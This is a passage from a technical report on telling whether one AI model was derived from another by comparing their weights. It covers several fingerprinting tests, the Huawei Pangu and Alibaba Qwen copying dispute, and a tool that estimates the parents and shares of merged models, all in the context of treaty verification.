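The verifier runs text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once by the outputs of the gate weights and once by those of the up weights. Suppose the gate outputs pair units 1 to 5 of one model with units 4, 1, 5, 3, 2 of the other. If the models are related, the up outputs should give the same list, even if the units have been reordered, but if they are unrelated, the two lists should be independent. The verifier measures the agreement between the lists with Spearman's correlation.

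The result is no longer an exact p-value, because nobody has proved that the two lists must be unrelated when the models are independent. Zhu and colleagues checked this by experiment. Across the 141 independent pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. For all 69 related pairs, they were again too small to represent. This is good evidence for models like these 21, but it is not the guarantee that the permutation test provides.

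Nobody can list all the changes that would leave a model's outputs intact, so the team also tested a drastic one. They took Vicuna v1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced each of its 32 feed-forward layers, one at a time, with a layer twice as wide that was trained to imitate the original. The replacement still matched Llama 2's layer in every case. The largest p-value was about 10^−26, for a layer that the replacement had imitated badly, and all the others were below 10^−173.

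### Tracing the layers of pruned models

Because the robust test can compare any layer with any other, it can also show where parts of a model came from. Meta had reported that it made two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, but the announcement did not say which layers it kept. Zhu and colleagues compared every block (one attention layer plus one feed-forward layer) of the large model with every block of the small ones and counted values below 0.0001 as matches.

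All 28 blocks of the 3B model matched blocks of the 32-block 8B model, in the same order, leaving blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model unmatched. The probability of even one false match by chance across the 896 comparisons was less than one in ten. Meta had also narrowed each feed-forward layer from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192, and in the first layer the remaining units came from throughout the original layer. For the 1B model, the test matched 13 of the 16 blocks. The other three probably descend from the 8B model too, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that a block is new.

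Ancestry can also be partial. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that contains some layers from Mistral 7B. In its first block, the attention query weights matched Mistral's with a p-value of about 10^−189, but the gate and up weights of the feed-forward layer showed no match, with p-values of 0.52 and 0.72. A rule that covers every descendant of a declared model would have to specify how much of a model must descend from it.

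### HuRef

The closest predecessor to Zhu and colleagues' test is the weight fingerprint in *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A model's weights, written as one long list, can be treated as a vector with billions of dimensions. Zeng and colleagues observed that the vector's direction hardly changes once pretraining has converged, even through later fine-tuning. When they deliberately trained a model to change that direction, the model was damaged.

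Reordering a model's units changes the direction of its weight vector but not its output. HuRef therefore multiplies certain weight matrices together so that the effects of reordering cancel out, and compares the products, rather than the weights themselves, by cosine similarity.

HuRef also deals with secrecy. Publishing the products could leak information about the weights, so the owner condenses the products into a short list of numbers, feeds it to an image generator and publishes the resulting picture. Related models produce pictures that look alike. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the data behind it, shows that the owner followed the procedure. For a treaty, this has some of the advantages of a commitment, since states could compare pictures without handing over weights, whereas the permutation and rank tests need both sets of weights.

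A cosine similarity is harder to interpret than a p-value because someone has to decide what counts as a high score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, measured scores of this type between Llama 2 and six of its derivatives. Lightly fine-tuned models scored above 0.99, but CodeLlama and Llemma scored only about 0.51. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found a HuRef score of 0.38 between Llama 2 and a separately trained DeepSeek model, though nearly all their other unrelated pairs scored close to zero. The two teams may have implemented the score differently, but their results suggest that a distant descendant may not score much higher than an unrelated model.

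Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a fingerprint that works better after long fine-tuning. They give a model 60 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and record how the model's attention to the other words shifts. Llemma's similarity to Llama 2 by this measure was 0.986, and unrelated families scored below 0.22. The inspector has to run both models and examine their internal computations.

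Deliberate disguise defeats some fingerprints, including HuRef's, although the robust test recognised all the disguised models that Zhu and colleagues tried it on.

### Spectral fingerprints

Several fingerprints published in 2026 use singular values. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are those amounts, from largest to smallest. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the singular values, so nobody has to align the units before comparing two models.

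He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, reduce the gate weights of each layer to one number. They divide the largest singular values by their sum, so that the resulting shares s₁, s₂, … add up to 1, and compute

f = exp(−(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …))

The value f is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equal shares give f = 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. Averaging f within each of eight groups of neighbouring layers gives a fingerprint of eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their fingerprints.

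On a first set of 29 pairs, the scores clearly separated related models from unrelated ones. Ordinary fine-tunes scored at least 0.97 against their relatives, models that had also been pruned, quantized or otherwise modified scored at least 0.91, and unrelated models scored at most 0.23. The separation was weaker on a larger set of 120 pairs drawn from 25 models. A related pair outscored an unrelated one 98.7 percent of the time, but this was the best of four settings that He and colleagues tried on the same pairs. With a threshold of 0.9, the fingerprint identified 27 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. At that rate, comparing a new model with a register of 1,000 unrelated models would produce about 44 false alarms. He and colleagues list such collisions and merged models as untested.

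Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, used all seven weight matrices in each block. For each matrix they computed how quickly the large singular values decrease, then compared how this number changes with depth in the two models. They assigned each of 128 derivatives of eight base models to the base model with the most similar signature. They got 126 right, and most of the difficulty came from two versions of the same Mistral model. They also aligned Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B and found the same four missing blocks as Zhu and colleagues, without running either model.

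Picking the best of eight candidates is easier than deciding whether two models are related. In the same study, fine-tunes of Llama 2 scored 0.97 or more against it, but the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.92. Three comparisons involving merged models scored between 0.80 and 0.87, and a copy of Llama 2 with 30 percent of its weights pruned scored 0.89. Because an unrelated model scored higher than some related ones, no single threshold would classify them all correctly.

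Chen and colleagues test finer distinctions on 57 real pairs of models, a set they doubled by adding slight noise to copies of the models. Of the real pairs, 27 are unrelated, 20 share a base model, and 10 are different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Models in a series share a maker and a recipe but usually no weights, so the permutation test would normally treat them as independent. Chen and colleagues' Trace score, which measures how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer, separated shared-base pairs from same-series pairs perfectly. It was less reliable at separating same-series pairs from unrelated ones, ranking them correctly 85 percent of the time. The in-between scores of same-series pairs can help identify who built a model, but a verifier could mistake them for evidence of copying.

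Most of these methods produce scores, and people can disagree about where to set the threshold, as they did over Huawei's Pangu model. Fewer methods produce p-values, although the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one other weight comparison, MDIR, that does.

### What a positive result establishes

A tiny p-value establishes that two models share ancestry. One may be a fine-tune of the other, or both may descend from a third model, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish these cases. The result is also the same regardless of the order in which the models are compared, so it can't show which of two companies copied the other. An investigator needs dates, training records or earlier versions of the models to determine that.

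The p-value also doesn't show how much a model has changed. Vicuna v1.5 is a light fine-tune of Llama 2 and Llemma is a heavy one, yet both got a value below 10^−307. The p-value measures how certain the relationship is, and with 32 layers of thousands of units to compare, it can reach its floor even after heavy fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues' other measure, subspace alignment, comes closer to measuring change. It compares the main directions in which two models' weight matrices act and concentrates on those that have moved most. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 5,200 and 52,000 examples, and alignment with the original fell steadily from 0.976 to 0.889 as the number of examples grew. But compressing Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits, without any further training, lowered it to 0.357. A treaty that required an alignment of at least 0.8 would exclude that compressed copy and admit a model fine-tuned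 on 52,000 new examples, even though the fine-tuned model is more likely to have lost its refusals.

None of the ancestry tests measures behaviour. A version of a declared model trained to help with weapons would pass as a relative just as easily as one trained to write poetry, so an inspector who admitted every model that tested as related would admit both.

Ancestry tests are more useful for enforcing a ban, where hashes are weakest. An inspector with access to the weights could use the robust test to recognise a forbidden model after fine-tuning, pruning or reordering, and would have good grounds to demand an explanation.

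A high p-value doesn't clear a model, because it means only that the test found no shared weights. The test would normally give the same result for a student trained entirely on the answers of a forbidden teacher. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, but its developers started from the weights of a Qwen model. Chen and colleagues' Trace score between it and that Qwen model is 0.999, so a comparison of weights identifies the Qwen parent but not the R1 teacher.

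## The dispute over Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion weights. The main evidence was a similarity score between the two models' weights. Huawei denied the allegation the next day.

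Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and build on the model if they keep the required notices. The dispute was therefore more about credit, and whether Huawei had described its training truthfully, than about permission.

### The accusation and the denial

Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several feed-forward networks (experts) in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. An ordinary "dense" model sends every token through the same feed-forward layers. Developers can convert a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its feed-forward weights into the experts, keeping the attention layers and training further. This is called upcycling, and HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had upcycled Qwen to make Pangu Pro MoE.

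Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had made key innovations in the architecture and that Pangu was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost. The line suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it is little evidence that Huawei copied the weights, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model and still train the model from scratch. Huawei's lab gave a consistent explanation, saying that it referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according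 to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. A former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's news digest *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy still available. The GitHub author had claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. A fuller version, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six authors from the "Honest AGI Community" and declares no funding or competing interests.

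### Standard-deviation curves

HonestAGI's method is simple enough to run in a few lines of code. Each attention layer has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. For each matrix, the analyst computes the standard deviation of all its entries, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. Repeating this for every layer gives four curves per model. The analyst then rescales each curve to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1,

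ŝ = (s − mean of the curve) / (standard deviation of the curve)

and computes the correlation between the two models' curves for the same type of matrix. If one model has fewer layers, its curve is stretched by linear interpolation. The rescaling makes curves easier to compare by eye but doesn't affect the correlation, which ignores such changes anyway.

Here are invented curves for three models with four layers each:

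| Layer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.059 | 0.029 |

Model B's weights are about twice as spread out as A's, but its curve dips and rises in the same places, and its correlation with A is 0.996. Model C's curve rises with depth and has no dip at layer 3, yet its correlation with A is still 0.87.

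Yoon and colleagues found correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. They compared twelve models in all and report that most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

They also tried the method on models whose origins were known. The curves of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, NVIDIA's fine-tune of a Llama model, were almost identical to those of its base model. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a dense model, still resembled that model.

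### How much a correlation of 0.927 proves

The score of 0.927 means that the two models' weights vary with depth in a very similar way. Copying would explain this, but a similar training recipe might too. Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within Alibaba's Qwen family. Different sizes of a Qwen model usually share a recipe but no weights, so a shared recipe can apparently produce correlations almost as high as 0.927. Chen and colleagues' Trace score had the same problem.

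Yoon and colleagues plotted similar curves for the feed-forward layers and found that Qwen2.5-14B differed substantially from another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, but closely resembled Pangu. Anyone who attributes the resemblance to a shared recipe would have to explain why Huawei's model was more like Qwen2.5-14B than one of Alibaba's own models was. This is a reasonable point, although it rests on a single comparison within the Qwen family.

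Yoon and colleagues' p-values overstate the evidence from their correlations, because the usual formula treats each layer as an independent observation. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance, as those of models A and C do. Twelve models also make only 66 pairs, too few to establish how often unrelated models score above 0.9.

The method is also easy to evade, so a low correlation would not have cleared Huawei. Someone could double the query weights and halve the key weights in a few layers, which would change both curves but not the model's output. Rescaling the whole curve wouldn't remove these changes, because they differ from layer to layer. In their work on spectral signatures, Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting degraded fingerprints based on the size of the weights but left those based on the shape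 of the spectrum stable.

Some of HonestAGI's accusations could not be shown from model weights. The paper calls Pangu's technical report a potential fabrication and asserts that its core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct". It is also inconsistent, giving Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another.

### A stronger test of the same models

In August 2025, *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) provided better evidence by introducing the MDIR test and applying it to the same two models. MDIR begins with the embedding table, which gives every token a list of numbers (5,120 in these models). Pangu and Qwen divide text into tokens differently, but they share 101,486 tokens.

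The test looks for the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. If the models are unrelated, this should look like a random rotation, which mixes all the positions in the list together. If one descends from the other, each position should correspond to a single position in the other model, possibly in a different order. Zhang measures this by finding the best one-to-one pairing of positions and adding up the matching entries of the rotation matrix. With n positions and a total of c, the p-value is at most roughly

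p ≈ n! × exp(−c²/2)

where the factor n! allows for having chosen the best of all possible pairings. For n = 5,120, a total below about 278 is no evidence at all, and the maximum is 5,120. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 3,862, which gives a p-value below 10^−3,000,000. Zhang also found very low values for the attention layers and for some of the feed-forward weights.

A p-value this small is not reliable as an exact figure. Zhang warns that, because of rounding errors in the calculation, the true value could be much larger, though still highly significant. The formula also assumes that every rotation is equally likely for unrelated models, which is an idealisation.

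The controls are more persuasive than the exponent. Zhang trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets, and MDIR matched only those that shared a starting point, not those that shared only a dataset. It also found no relationship between large models from different companies, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. A later version of the work traced all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, where Zhu and colleagues' robust test had matched 13.

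Zhang concludes that Pangu reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B. If the calculation is right, neither chance nor similar training data is a plausible explanation, and it's hard to see how Huawei's account of independent training could be complete. Like Zhu and colleagues' tests, MDIR can't show which model came first, so Zhang relies on the release dates. Huawei released Pangu about nine months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B. Both sets of weights were public and the test runs on a PC within an hour, so anyone could check the result.

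### AWM

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) cites the Pangu dispute as a reason for needing better fingerprints. It reports tests on other upcycled models and on models with very long further training, but not on Pangu itself. Zeng had also led the work on HuRef, which often fails after such training.

AWM compares two models as follows:

1. Take the tokens that both models know and compare the positions in their embedding tables, much as MDIR does. A matching algorithm pairs the positions and notes any whose sign has flipped.
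2. Put the query and key matrices of one model into the order this gives.
3. Compare the matrices layer by layer with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA).
4. Average the scores over all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, score every possible pair of layers first and use the best overall pairing.

CKA is useful because someone can rotate the query and key weights in certain ways without changing the model's output. For a matrix X with one row per embedding position, CKA works with the table XXᵀ, which records how similar each row is to every other row. If somebody multiplies X by a rotation U, the table stays the same:

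(XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

CKA then measures how well the two models' tables agree, roughly as a correlation would. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the result. Zeng and colleagues use a version that corrects for a bias in small samples. The whole comparison takes under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

The test set had 150 pairs of models. Sixty pairs were related, ten for each of six kinds of change: ordinary fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, adding images or sound, pruning, and upcycling. The other 90 pairs came from two groups of ten unrelated models, one with about 7 billion weights each and the other with about 13 billion, by comparing every model with the others in its group. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one.

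Zeng and colleagues report most of the related pairs as distances from the unrelated average, measured in standard deviations. Converting a few of these back to the original scale gives approximate scores:

| Derivative | What its developers did | AWM score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 99.95 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Upcycled a dense Qwen model | about 49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Trained Qwen2.5 on 5.5 trillion more tokens | about 38 |
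| Llama 3.2 3B | Pruned a larger Llama and trained further | about 30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pruned a larger Llama more heavily | about 4 |

HuRef could not distinguish Qwen2.5-Coder from an unrelated model. AWM scored all ten upcycled models far above the unrelated pairs, which suggests that it would recognise a model made in the way HonestAGI alleged. But seven of the ten belong to one series, LLaMA-MoE, which limits the variety of the sample.

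The perfect result also depends on the threshold. A cautious examiner who required a score of 20 before accusing anyone would miss Llama 3.2 1B. Catching it would require a threshold between 1.5 and about 4, much closer to the unrelated models' scores.

### False matches on a long list

HonestAGI accused one company of copying one model. A treaty inspector would have a harder job, because a new model might descend from any of the declared models. If the test wrongly matches 1 percent of unrelated pairs, comparing the new model with 1,000 unrelated models should produce about ten false matches. Even if the test also finds a real ancestor on the list, only about one match in eleven would be correct.

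If the errors are independent, other error rates give these figures:

| False matches per comparison | Expected among 1,000 models | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | over 99.99 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 percent |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | 5 percent |

AWM made no errors on its 90 unrelated pairs, but even if those pairs were independent, its true error rate could be up to 3.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would mean about 33 false matches on the list. The real rate is probably far lower, since the unrelated scores were all so close to zero. But demonstrating a rate of 1 in 20,000 by testing alone would require about 60,000 independent unrelated pairs with no errors. The permutation test doesn't require this because its error rate follows from how it works.

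Some methods would do much worse. Zeng and colleagues also tested REEF, which compares models' internal activations. It gave many unrelated pairs scores above 80, including 94.3 for the original Llama and OpenLLaMA, which share no weights. With a threshold strict enough to limit false matches to 1 percent, REEF found only 30 percent of the related pairs and HuRef found 87 percent.

An inspector can reduce the damage from false matches by treating a match as a reason to investigate. A second test that makes different mistakes would remove many false matches, as would evidence from outside the weights, such as training records. Two tests that both rely on embedding tables, as AWM and MDIR do, might fail on the same pairs of models.

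### Who could examine secret weights

The Pangu dispute was unusually easy to investigate because both companies had published their weights. When weights are secret, neither side would give them to a rival, let alone to an anonymous group on GitHub. A third party trusted by both sides would have to inspect the two models, or at least run a program on them.

If both companies are in one country, the examiner could be a court-appointed expert or a regulator. Companies in rival countries would each suspect the other's regulator, so an international inspectorate or a joint team would be more plausible. The trusted execution environments that Scher and Thiergart discuss might let both sides approve a program in advance, load their weights and receive only the score, though both would still have to trust the hardware.

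Both methods require little computation. AWM needs only the embedding table and the query and key matrices, and a small computer kept on the owner's premises could run it. HonestAGI's method needs even less. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so its four curves contain only 192 numbers, which a company could disclose without giving away the model. But the company could make those numbers up, so an examiner would have to compute them from the actual weights and check that those weights have the same hash as the model in use.

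The parties should also agree on the test and its threshold before anyone sees a score. Otherwise the accuser can choose the method that gives the highest similarity, and the accused can dismiss any result as arbitrary.

An accused developer also needs a way to prove its innocence. A company that trains a model from scratch could publish commitments to its random starting weights and to copies saved regularly during training. If it were later accused of copying, it could show the committed files to the examiner, who would test whether the finished model was trained from those starting weights and re-run parts of the training. Commitments made only after an accusation would be much weaker evidence, because the company could have prepared the files to support its account.

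## Recovering the parents of merged models

The tests so far compare two models at a time, but a merge has at least two parents. Zhang and colleagues included in their tests of ATTNDIFF a model made by combining the weights of three others. The plain cosine similarity between its weights and those of each parent was about 0.999. An inspector with only one of those parents on a list would see a near-perfect match and have no reason to look for the other two.

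*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool of the same name for estimating which models went into a merge and in what proportions.

### How people merge models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. In the notation of *Merge and Conquer* (2026), a paper on teaching models new languages, the merged weights are

θ_merge = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

where the shares w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. The parents usually have the same architecture and descend from the same base model, so that corresponding weights do similar jobs.

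A more flexible method is task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced. They subtract the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model and call this weight difference a task vector, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base. Anyone can then add several task vectors to the base model in chosen amounts:

θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

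With one task vector and λ = 1, this gives back the fine-tuned model. With two task vectors, it gives a model that can do both tasks. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from eight image-recognition tasks, and the combined models kept an average of 98.9 percent of the specialised models' accuracy. A negative λ reduces a behaviour. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent.

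Merging models requires no further training. Someone downloads the parents, combines their weights and saves the result. *Darwin Family* (2026) sets a separate mixing ratio for every weight matrix and aims to improve a model's reasoning without gradient-based training. A rule that limits further training, like the one in the draft AI treaty discussed later, might therefore not cover merges. Merges are also common. According to *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), by early 2024 hobbyists' merges dominated the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

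### Missing parents on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parents but doesn't require it. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues tried to map the site's models and the links between them in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). Over 60 percent of their map was unknown, mainly because uploaders had not said which model they started from. The team also found that 1,612 of the 33,870 source models it identified were no longer on the site, including a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that 3,038 links still pointed to.

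In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence and modification-method fields empty.

Most existing parent labels are correct. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) checked 101 of them with a new measure of distance between weights. Two models appeared unrelated to their stated parents, and several others were closer to a different model than to the one named. For example, eight fine-tunes listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent but were almost identical to the base version Alibaba made it from.

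Ritch's measure also has the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues' merge illustrates. A half-and-half merge of two Qwen models was the same distance from both, about 0.145, which is typical between an ordinary fine-tune and its base. To recognise a merge, an inspector has to compare it with several candidate parents at once.

### Sampling the same weights in every model

modelDNA doesn't download whole models. For each weight matrix, it hashes a fixed seed together with the matrix's role (such as "attention query") and its layer number. The result determines which 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights to read. The choice doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so the tool reads exactly the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, this means fetching 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and it takes around two minutes.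 The finished fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes.

Because the positions match, the fingerprint of a merge is a mixture of its parents' fingerprints. If every weight in the merge is 70 percent of A's weight plus 30 percent of C's, the same holds for every sampled weight. Writing y for the merge's samples and x₁, x₂, … for those of the candidate parents,

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

and the task is to find the shares α.

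Some merging methods fit this equation only approximately. Slerp moves from one parent to the other along an arc rather than a straight line, but the parents are usually so close that the two paths nearly coincide. DARE randomly discards many of the changes in each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate, so individual weights deviate from the equation but their average matches it. TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicts where parents moved a weight in opposite directions. Bin Adil and Aamir expect the errors from DARE and TIES to average out over the sample.

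### Why the shares must add up to one

Take models with only two weights each. A and C are fine-tunes of the same base, and somebody has merged them 70/30.

| Model | Weights | Difference from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (5, 4) | (0, 0) |
| A | (5.2, 4.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| C | (4.9, 4.3) | (−0.1, 0.3) |
| Merge | (5.11, 4.16) | (0.11, 0.16) |

An inspector who doesn't know the recipe looks for shares of the base, A and C that reproduce (5.11, 4.16). The true shares are 0, 0.7 and 0.3. But 0.227, 0.51 and 0.27 also reproduce it exactly, as do infinitely many other combinations, because there are three unknowns and only two equations. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 adds a third equation and leaves only the true solution. The false shares above are ruled out because they add up to 1.007.

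To find it, write the base's share as 1 − a − c, where a and c are the shares of A and C. The base weights then cancel, leaving only the differences in the right-hand column:

0.2a − 0.1c = 0.11
0.1a + 0.3c = 0.16

Three times the first equation plus the second gives 0.7a = 0.49, so a = 0.7 and c = 0.3.

A real fit uses about 500,000 sampled weights, so there are far more equations than unknowns and no exact ties. No mixture fits perfectly either, and the tool uses least squares, which picks the shares with the smallest total squared error. The remaining trouble is that all the candidates point in almost the same direction, since each consists of the base plus a small change. For two candidates of equal length with cosine similarity c, solving the least-squares equations can magnify relative errors by a factor of up to

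(1 + c) / (1 − c)

This value is 1 when the candidates are at right angles, 199 when their cosine is 0.99, and about 10,000 when it is 0.9998. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine of 0.9998 between Llama 2 and a light fine-tune called Nous-Hermes, and they report that the unconstrained fit produced only noise.

The remedy is the same as in the small example. If x₀ is the base and the shares add up to 1, substituting for the base's share gives

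y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The inspector now fits weight differences instead of whole models. Ilharco and colleagues found that the differences produced by fine-tuning on different tasks are usually nearly at right angles to each other, which brings the factor down towards 1. In the example, the cosine between A and C is 0.9986, but the cosine between their differences from the base is 0.14.

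The requirement that the shares total 1 doesn't exclude task arithmetic, even though its λ values can add up to anything. Multiplying out its formula gives the base model a share of 1 − λ₁ − λ₂ − …, so the shares total 1 as long as the base is among the candidates.

### Three models with known recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models whose history is public.

The first, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, has two parents whose shares vary with depth. In the attention layers, one parent's share goes from 0 at the first layer through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 to 1 at the last, and in the feed-forward layers it runs the opposite way. The tool estimated the shares separately for each layer, and its attention curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the published one and was off by at most 0.048. The feed-forward curve had a correlation of 0.970 and was visibly wrong only at the first layer, where the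 two parents are so alike that no method could tell their shares apart. Over the whole model, the tool estimated 64.4 percent of one parent and 35.6 percent of the other.

Monarch-7B is a DARE-type merge of three models. Its author gave the shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, each within 0.011 of the stated share.

AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B alone. When the candidates were Monarch-7B and two decoys, the tool correctly gave Monarch-7B a share of 100 percent and the decoys almost nothing. But when Bin Adil and Aamir left out Monarch-7B and offered more distant ancestors, the tool gave one of those ancestors a share of 44 percent. That share doesn't correspond to any step in making the model. The tool always finds the best mixture of the candidates it has, even if the real parents are not among them.

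### Telling a merge from a sibling

A good fit is weak evidence of a merge, because any mixture of models from one family lies close to every other member. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore ask how much better the mixture fits than the best single candidate does:

gain = 1 − (error of the mixture) / (error of the best single candidate)

An exact merge has a gain near 1, but a model that only shares a base with the candidates still has a gain well above zero, for geometric reasons. Suppose S, A and C are separate fine-tunes of one base, and their weight differences from that base have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The squared distance from S to either A or C is 2, but the squared distance from S to the midpoint between A and C is only 1.5. Mixing A and C therefore removes a quarter of the squared error, even though S is not a merge.

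| Model | Gain | Tool's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact merge | near 1 | Merge |
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | 0.78 | Merge |
| Merge with later fine-tuning | about 0.4 | Merge |
| Sibling that is not a merge | about 0.25 | Not certified as a merge |
| Monarch-7B | 0.219 | Ambiguous |

The tool reports a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30, just above the level for siblings. Monarch-7B is a real merge, but its gain is below this threshold, partly because DARE's random deletions leave errors that no mixture can remove, and partly because two of its parents are nearly the same model. Its gain is also lower than a typical sibling's, so no gain threshold could accept Monarch-7B and reject the siblings. The tool prints the correct shares for Monarch-7B and labels the case ambiguous.

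The threshold may also need to rise with the number of candidates. In the geometric example, if a third unrelated fine-tune were added, the squared error would fall by a third instead of a quarter. Adding the base to the candidates would cancel the effect, because S is closer to the base than to any mixture of the others.

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, and they apply the same caution to the tool's basic job of naming a single parent. The tool combines four kinds of evidence, including the standard-deviation curves from the Pangu dispute, into a probability, and names a parent only if that probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. When two related candidates are nearly tied, it doesn't choose between them. If it can't compute one kind of evidence, it substitutes the average for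 unrelated models, so that missing data never counts in favour of a match.

### Results on 15 real models

To test whether the tool could identify a model's parent, Bin Adil and Aamir chose 15 models whose makers had documented their origins and compared each with eight possible parents. The tool ranked the right parent first for all 13 models they scored, and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66.

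They had set the other two models aside in advance as cases the tool could not handle. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported no match and noted that the layer counts differed. The other was a compressed copy in a format the tool cannot unpack. The tool gave no verdict on this copy, although it ranked the true parent first on the remaining evidence.

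Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that 13 models is a small sample. By the calculation applied to AWM, zero errors in 107 pairs is still consistent with a false-match rate of up to about 2.8 percent. Only one of the 13 models, AlphaMonarch-7B, has a merge in its ancestry. The tool placed it in the right family but did not detect the merge, because the initial scan flags a possible merge only when a model matches two different families. The evidence for recovering recipes therefore comes from the two merges with published shares, and both were cooperative cases.

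An uncooperative developer could defeat the method by reordering the merged model's hidden units so that the sampled positions no longer correspond. The singular values would still match, and the tool flags matching singular values with mismatched positions as suspicious, but it could not recover the parents' shares unless someone first restored the order. The tool also rejects merges that stack layers from different models and, like any comparison of weights, does not detect distillation.

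### Which entry covers a 70/30 merge?

Suppose a treaty's register lists model A. A company averages A's weights with those of U, an undeclared model, in a 70 to 30 ratio and deploys the result. An ancestry test would match the new model with A, and an inspector with a copy of U could use modelDNA to find A's 70 percent share. The register would still need a rule for whether A's entry covers the new model.

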